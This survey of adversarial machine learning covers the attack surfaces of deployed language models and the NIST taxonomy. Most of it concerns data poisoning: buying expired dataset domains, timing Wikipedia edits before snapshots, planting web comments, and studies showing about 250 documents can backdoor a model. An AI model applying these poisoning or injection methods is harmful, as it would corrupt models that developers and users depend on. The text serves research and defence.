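# Attack surfaces of deployed machine learning systems: public training data, queries and live interaction

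## What a deployed machine learning system exposes to attackers

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Programmers write a training procedure that uses the examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input. A large language model has billions of parameters. A deployed system is a model in daily use and the software around it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and defences against them. The field exists because much of what goes into a model comes from people its developer doesn't know, some of whom want it to misbehave.

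A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something into it or get something out of it. A language-model assistant's attack surface spans its whole lifecycle and is much larger than that of a spam filter from twenty years ago, which received emails and sorted them.

### From web pages to a working assistant

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that answers questions in a chat window and can search the web. The developer starts by collecting far more text than people could read, because language models improve with more data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a 2022 estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Most of this text comes from the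 public web, where anyone can publish a page, so this is the first point at which a stranger's material enters the system. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever owns an address on the day its content is downloaded decides what that entry contains. Developers filter what they collect, so not every planted page gets through. The chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set is its inclusion probability.

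Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token of all this text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not behave like an assistant until later stages, called post-training, turn it into one. In a common recipe, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. These datasets are small compared with the web, and developers choose them more carefully, but many people contribute to them, sometimes including ordinary users, so attackers can also target post-training. Developers who skip pretraining and build on somebody else's model take a further risk, because its maker may have put a fault in it.

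How much outsiders can see depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can inspect them and alter a private copy. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can only send text and receive text back, sometimes with the probability that the model assigned to each token.

For each request, the software around a deployed model combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any search results into one long text. Attackers can insert text through the user's message or through the search results, which neither the user nor the developer wrote. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing or sending messages. It is more exposed because the result of each action is added to the text and shapes the next action.

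Information can also leak through the same routes. An answer can repeat memorised training text, the system prompt, or a private document that the assistant fetched for the user. Thousands of answers together can reveal facts about the model's parameters. An agent can also leak text through the messages it sends or the addresses it visits. If the developer later trains on the conversations, the model can memorise what users typed and repeat it to others.

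### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers' goals using three terms from computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs the attacker chooses, as when spam passes a filter. An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting useful service, by slowing the system down or making it so unreliable that they switch it off. An attack on confidentiality extracts private facts about the model, its training data or its users. Attacks on integrity and availability are hard to distinguish in practice because attackers often use the same methods for both.

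Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where they know its internal parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, doubt that anyone attacks in complete ignorance. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures, train a substitute model on them, use full knowledge of the substitute to design an attack, and then try that attack on the real target. Attacks often transfer from the substitute to the target, so keeping the parameters secret protects a system less than one might hope. Defenders test under white-box assumptions to learn how bad the worst case is.

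The last element is capability, and three capabilities matter most for the assistant: writing some of its training data, sending it queries, and writing content it reads while it works. Attackers combine these elements in different ways. A seller who wants the assistant to recommend a certain product has an integrity goal, black-box access and the ability to publish web pages. A competitor who wants to copy the assistant has a confidentiality goal and needs only an account.

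### Four attacks and two formulas

The main attacks differ in when the attacker acts and what the attacker changes. They are easy to confuse because they all end with a model doing something its developer did not intend.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | The parameters, by placing chosen examples in the training data |
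| Evasion | After training | The input, so that a finished model gets it wrong |
| Indirect prompt injection | After training | The input, by hiding instructions in material that the model reads while working and then follows as if its user had given them |
| Model extraction | After training | Nothing; the attacker copies the model, or recovers facts about its internals, from its answers |

A common way to extract a model is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. A backdoor is misbehaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular word, pattern or situation, called the trigger, is present. It fits two rows of the table because the attacker usually plants it by poisoning and later sets it off through the input. For all of these attacks except extraction, researchers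 usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

The difference between changing parameters and changing inputs is also visible in the mathematics. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct output. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output for $x$ gets further from $y$. Training means choosing the parameters that make the average loss over the data $D$ as small as possible:

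$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

In pretraining, $x$ is a stretch of text, $y$ is the token that comes next, and the loss is large when the model gave that token a low probability. A poisoner changes $D$. If the attacker wrote a share $p$ of the training data (the poison rate), the training procedure minimises

$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

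where each $L$ is the average loss on that part of the data. Suppose that every poisoned example contains a trigger which hardly occurs in the clean data. A model with enough parameters can then make both terms small at once, by behaving normally without the trigger and badly with it. Nothing in the formula penalises that solution, and ordinary tests on clean data will not reveal it.

In evasion, training is over and $\theta$ is fixed. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

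$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The set $S$ holds the allowed changes, for instance those that alter no pixel by more than a tiny amount. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises the loss, then nudge every pixel in the direction that does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the success of such small nudges to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. For example, if a model sums 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.1, moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attackers search through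 substitutions instead.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose parameters that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change to the input. In practice, this means training on attacked images with their correct labels. Against their strongest attacks, the resulting models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs. This method, called adversarial training, remains in standard use, and *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) lists it among the most effective defences in practice. It usually makes models somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

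These formulas describe the worst case, and real attackers may not use them. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation.

### Why ordinary software security carries over only in part

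Herpig points out in *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* that most conventional attacks also work against machine learning systems. An insider can leak a model, and a flood of requests can bring down its server. The usual protections against such attacks still apply.

Faults in a model's learned behaviour are harder to locate and repair than flaws in ordinary code. A flaw in an ordinary program is generally in a specific place, such as a missing check on the length of an input, so a programmer can find the line, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer works. In a poisoned model, the code is sound and the training procedure fit the data as intended, but the misbehaviour is spread across the parameters and mixed with everything useful the model learned. This makes diagnosability a problem, meaning how readily a developer can tell whether a model was tampered with, what caused the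 misbehaviour, and whether a repair worked.

Language models have an additional weakness, which Vassilev and colleagues compare to the flaw behind SQL injection: they receive data and instructions through a single channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for names or addresses. Programmers can prevent the attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format guarantees that it will treat the web page only as data.

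Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs. Some theoretical results also show limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers adopt a defence because it seems to work, and rely on it until someone designs an attack specifically against it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks and got past 13 published defences against evasion.

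### From spam filters to adversarial images

Spam filters were the first practical case researchers studied. A simple filter of the early 2000s scored each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, added up the scores and blocked any message above a threshold. Spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and gives up if the changes cost more than a delivered message is worth. The filter's designer then adjusts the filter to that strategy. They assumed the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter.

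In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how to poison SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, by sending it emails full of dictionary words. After the victim correctly labelled these emails as spam and retrained, the filter began to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and to filter out legitimate mail. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, made the filter useless. Because the emails were very long, the poisoned share was much higher when measured by text than by number of messages. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as much text as the original data.

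The theory of poisoning goes back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest evasion attacks to this paper, but Papernot and colleagues more accurately describe that line of work as an analysis of corrupted training data. It showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ if an adversary controls more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the examples, so 90% accuracy can't be guaranteed if the adversary controls more than about 9%. The bound concerns overall accuracy, and a backdoor can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

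By 2013 many researchers hoped that more complex, nonlinear models would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recall that Šrndić and Laskov, who designed a detector of malicious PDF files, evaded it with only 0.025% of their samples. But their attack suited linear models. Biggio and colleagues instead calculated which changes would most mislead a nonlinear model, and evaded such models the same year. In December 2013 *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, reported the same weakness in the deep networks that were then transforming image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Changes that people could hardly see made a network label one picture after another as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, tiny calculated changes reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable left it at 51%. Some altered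 digits also fooled other networks, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Later networks have the weakness too, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies how general it is.

### The NIST taxonomy

The literature grew by more than 11,000 papers in the roughly three and a half years to July 2024, and different communities used different words for the same attacks. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, is an attempt at a common vocabulary. It restructures the part on generative AI in the version NIST published in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as the assistant described above. They then sort attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may aim to compromise a system's integrity,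 availability or privacy (their word for confidentiality). For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which users get round the developer's restrictions on a model. They also list four capabilities for attackers of generative systems: control of training data, query access, control of the resources a model reads while working, and control of the model itself. The guidance is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk.

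They also write that the "sophistication and impacts" of attacks "have been increasing steadily". The claim that attacks are getting easier, meaning that the work factor (the effort and money an attacker must spend to succeed) is falling, needs separate evidence, because attacks could become more damaging without becoming easier.

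## How an outsider gets material into public training data

For years, researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled some share of the training data, then measured how badly the model misbehaved or whether a defence caught the bad examples. Few of them asked how the attacker would get the examples into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is about this question. In a 2023 talk on the work, Carlini said there were about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and almost no real attacks. Carlini's explanation was that researchers tend to study how much damage an attack could do and neglect whether anyone could carry it out.

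An attacker who publishes a web page can't be sure that a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, will find it, or that the makers of a dataset will keep it. For a more dependable attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for ways to change the content at addresses that a dataset is already certain to include.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses instead of image files. LAION-5B, for example, pairs the addresses of five billion pictures with captions, and developers download the pictures themselves. Its maintainers publish only the list because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy concerns.

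Split-view poisoning exploits the time between when the maintainers compile the list and when a developer downloads the files. Suppose that one address on the list originally led to a photograph on a small business's website. Some years later the business closes and its domain registration expires, so anyone can buy the name. An attacker who buys it can put any picture at the old address, and every later download of the dataset will fetch that picture. The maintainers and the developer have then seen different versions of the same dataset, hence the name. The attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen, only to keep paying for the domain. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself, so an attack that needs particular captions requires finding expired domains whose images are already listed with them.

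Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022 to find out how much of each dataset was for sale. They counted a domain as expired if every lookup failed, and as buyable if it had expired and a registrar was offering it. The table gives their results for six of the datasets. The last two columns are minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
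|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in the meantime. On its release day, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. By buying the domains with the lowest price per image, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year at 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

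This attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived over twelve months, about 15 million a month. They served no images, so they poisoned nobody. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary crawling, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even under these strict rules, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

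The researchers then tested whether so little control could change a model. They chose ten categories of object, such as apples, and paired each with an unrelated picture. For each category, they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M whose captions mentioned the object and whose domains were for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with the unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. The domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy to match pictures with captions gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label, at a poison rate of 0.00025% per picture. In a parallel test, they placed harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged about nine in ten of them as indecent. The sample was small, with ten pictures per test and a single training run. The attack is narrow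 but hard to notice, because it changes how the model treats one chosen picture without affecting its general ability.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. For CC-3M, they had the original files and could compare how the images looked. They found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. LAION-400M was much harder to search because images on the web often change for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images differed from the originals. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. That makes a large attack before August 2022 unlikely, but the search could have missed a small one. It also ended before they had published the method.

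### Checking that the files are the same

The obvious protection is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The maintainers publish a hash of each image beside its address. The download program computes the hash of what it receives and discards any image that doesn't match, including a poisoned one served by an attacker who has bought the domain.

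Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where a standard hash check is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this check, and that three more had been released without hashes after they first circulated their findings. By the paper's final version, the maintainers of six datasets had added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

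People who download a dataset don't always check its published hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The maintainers of LAION-400M made hash checks optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Site owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other surviving images, so requiring an exact hash match would discard far more harmless pictures than poisoned ones. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so they would keep more of the data. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Both kinds of hash can only show whether a file has changed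 since the maintainers saw it, so neither protects against poison that was there from the start.

Despite these repairs, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes buying expired domains as a way to get material into large datasets. It also calls for ways to detect when someone has hijacked a trusted source.

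### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The makers of text datasets more often publish the text itself, so there is no later download for an attacker to intercept. The attacker has to alter the source before the dataset makers copy it. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a malicious edit can enter a dataset even though editors undo half of all vandalism within about five minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, from which developers build their datasets. If the snapshot program reaches an article while a malicious edit is standing, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for timing an edit to land just before the copy.

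The timing is possible because the copying is so regular. When they studied it, the English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, at almost the same speed every time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the start time as it happens. An attacker can therefore estimate when the program will reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

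$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the bracketed term is how long the program took to reach the article last time. If it took nine hours then, it will take about nine hours now. Wikimedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but it can be estimated from the public edit history. The program must have reached the article between the last edit included in the old snapshot and the first edit missing from it, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow that interval. Most of the resulting predictions were right to within about half an hour.

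Wikipedia editors don't remove all vandalism quickly. In eighteen months of edit history to June 2022, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, but editing too early gives editors time to remove the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a single edit, timed to best balance these risks, would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

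The researchers never tried poisoning Wikipedia, since that would have been vandalism, and their estimate could be too high or too low. They picked the best timing with hindsight, and limits on editing speed and bans on accounts would stop anyone from poisoning articles on that scale. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about only a few articles could keep trying. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied, and developers of models for those languages often depend more on Wikipedia.

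Wikimedia could defend its snapshots in two ways. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day. Vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, a figure raised by a few edits that last much longer, so random order would protect about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in that time, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much with neglected articles, or with false statements plausible enough that no editor objects. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the flaw when Carlini and colleagues reported it, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshot procedure.

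Wikipedia has also become a smaller share of training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, the open dataset for the Olmo 3 models of 2025, it makes up 0.067% of the documents. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for which Carlini and colleagues had no good defence. Nobody has a trusted earlier copy of the whole web to compare the archive with, and no community of editors reverts bad changes.

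### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can reach this much larger body of text without owning or buying any website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where software can post the same message on thousands of pages. Propagandists already use such software to sway human readers. Here the intended readers are crawlers. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will end up using, so everything depends on the inclusion probability, which Graf and colleagues estimate with a method they call HalfLife. They split it into three factors:

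$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

A page is injectable if an attacker can put text on it. To estimate the share of injectable pages, one study examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl and detected comment systems on 3.4% of them.

A comment is captured if it remains after a program strips the page to plain text by removing menus, buttons and layout code. Graf and colleagues used saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with invented questions and answers averaging about 38 words, and 71.9% of these were captured.

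The text then has to get past the filters with which developers clean their data. Using the published filters of Dolma 3, they found that rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing kept 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%. The full estimate is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

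or about 0.13%. To turn this into effort, they needed a target. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they tested. Getting 250 documents included takes 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts.

That figure counts every page the attacker tries, including the great majority that have no comment section. The attacker has to post 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments, which automated software can easily do.

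The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, since the 3.4% covers all pages with a comment system, including those that strangers can't use. In another count by Graf and colleagues, of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to roughly 820,000, though the number of posted comments stays the same. Spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page would lower the odds further. It is also uncertain whether 250 is the right target, since a short comment at the bottom of someone else's article may affect a model less than a document written as poison.

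A comment's content has little effect on whether it survives filtering. The filters work on whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it. Ordinary comments survived 7.2% of the time, close to the rate for planted ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, survival did not rise significantly. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages well. Open dataset makers publish their sources and filtering tools, so an attacker could look for the kind of page that tends to survive. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

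To guard against planted comments, developers could strip comments out before training or filter them separately, and could treat pages that accept anonymous posts with more suspicion. Website owners could require accounts or limit how often anyone can post. There is reason to take these precautions, because small models that Graf and colleagues trained on planted comments shifted towards the planted opinions.

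### Why advertisements fail and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't get text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay a network to place text on thousands of respectable sites. The page that a website sends out contains only an empty slot and a short program. When a reader opens the page, the program runs an auction and fetches the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running any programs, so it saves the empty slot. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, they found no text advertisements.

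Some crawlers run a page's programs, as a browser would. On 10,000 pages loaded that way, most ad slots filled, but 76% of the advertisements sat inside frames that browsers keep separate from the surrounding page, so their text never became part of it. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all topic links generated by Google and stray fragments of code, none of it written by an advertiser.

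Poisoned pages may change before a model trains on them, because some developers first have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph of four kinds of poisoned page in the style of Wikipedia. Poison made of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and poison that relied on exact repetition survived in 1.0%. In pages meant to make a model answer dangerous requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3% of pages. Paraphrasing keeps meaning but discards odd wording, so it protects well against triggers made of unusual text but poorly against propaganda.

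### Campaigns aimed at training data

Some people are already openly trying to poison training data, many of them artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. Nightshade, a free tool released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that cause a model to learn the wrong thing from it. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may start to draw something else when a user asks for a dog. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to one prompt, and that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. The paper also cites later work in which protective alterations of this kind weakened once trainers adapted, or simply enlarged the pictures before training. The download count doesn't show how many altered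 pictures people published, or whether any commercial image generator has been harmed.

Website owners can use a crawler tarpit, such as Nepenthes, released in January 2025, which answers a crawler with an endless maze of linked pages full of machine-generated nonsense. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but the nonsense can end up in a dataset. Crawlers do visit fake sites in large numbers. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a 2026 presentation at the Internet Engineering Task Force, described a website for a fictitious company that received a billion requests in five months, over 75% of them from five bots.

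Poison Fountain, launched around the start of 2026, is more openly hostile. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and relays a claim to *The Register* that its members work for major US AI companies. Website owners who support the project set their servers to recognise crawlers and pass them on to its feed, which generates new text or code for every request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these outputs and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one error in 68%, such as an invented fact or reversed program logic, though almost all of the material looked normal.

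Zhang and colleagues then ran the material through four public sets of filters. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. The filters for C4, FineWeb and DCLM, three public datasets built from Common Crawl, kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of Poison Fountain's prose, respectively. They removed prose because it resembled technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters kept even less genuine documentation, at 0.3%. Material from three published poisoning attacks also passed at nearly the same rate as its clean counterparts. Filters of this sort check punctuation, repetition and fluency, and an attacker can satisfy all of these checks with text that is factually wrong.

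Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed and 495 from the Nepenthes maze, all from addresses that the tools' own developers run. The one independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues could check didn't appear in the archive. The code would reach a dataset like StarCoder2's only if somebody uploaded it to a site like GitHub, because StarCoder2's makers took their data from code repositories and not from web pages. Another tool already automates such uploads. In the finished FineWeb dataset, a search of two crawls with 443 million documents found one page of Nepenthes nonsense. FineWeb's data end in June 2025, too early to include Poison Fountain.

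Fourteen documents is far below 250, and even that comparison makes the project look more effective than the evidence supports. In a backdoor attack, every poisoned document teaches the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's documents each contain different mistakes, and there is no evidence that a few hundred of those would change a model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. Such activists had their most visible success by another route, when DuckDuckGo's AI search repeated a false story about Donald Trump's death. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that they had helped to spread the story for AI systems to pick up. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so outsiders can't count how much of this material their models have been trained on.

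## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

An attacker who can get text into a training set still has to know how much is needed to change the model. Researchers have worked with two hypotheses. One is that clean text dilutes the poison, so the attacker must write a fixed share of the data. The other is that a model learns the bad behaviour after training on a fixed number of examples, however much clean text is in the set.

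The larger the model, the more the two hypotheses differ on how many documents an attacker needs, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data must plant about 7,000 documents for the smaller model, 155,000 for the larger one, and 6.5 million for a dataset of 11 trillion tokens. If the attacker needs a fixed number, a few hundred documents might be enough for all three. Growth therefore protects models under the fixed-share hypothesis but exposes them under the fixed-number hypothesis, because developers collect more pages from strangers while the attacker needs no more documents than before.

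Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data measured the amount of poison as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into chatbots with clean post-training. They tried four attacks: making the model produce nonsense, changing its beliefs, making it answer forbidden requests, and making it reveal its prompt. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of the four still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbot. The nonsense attack still had one at 0.001%. But every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed number of documents, and the results are consistent with either one determining whether an attack works.

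### Seventy-two models and a nonsense backdoor

The attacker's target of 250 documents in the estimate for planted comments comes from an experiment that separated the two. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight pairings of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

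The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model, whereas a backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers only shows once post-training has taught the model to refuse. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

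$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had visibly broken down.

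With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poison rates behind this result are tiny. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, and for the 13-billion-parameter model the share is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

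For the 600-million-parameter model, the poisoned share of the training data is 0.0035%. The share differed more than twentyfold between the two models, but the attack worked about as well on both. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in each run, after the model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents.

This is likely because training on clean text without the trigger does not penalise the model's response to the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

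Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, Pythia, and resumed its training on mixtures with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the model needed more of them when each batch, the group of examples used for one adjustment of the parameters, contained many. Poisoned examples from the web would rarely be that concentrated. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to be adjusted toward the backdoor a certain number of times, and that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch wastes some of them.

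Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although all the mixtures had worked almost perfectly at first. One backdoor faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such cases, they drew no general rule. Because the backdoors decayed, success at the end of a poisoned run is an upper estimate of what remains after more training.

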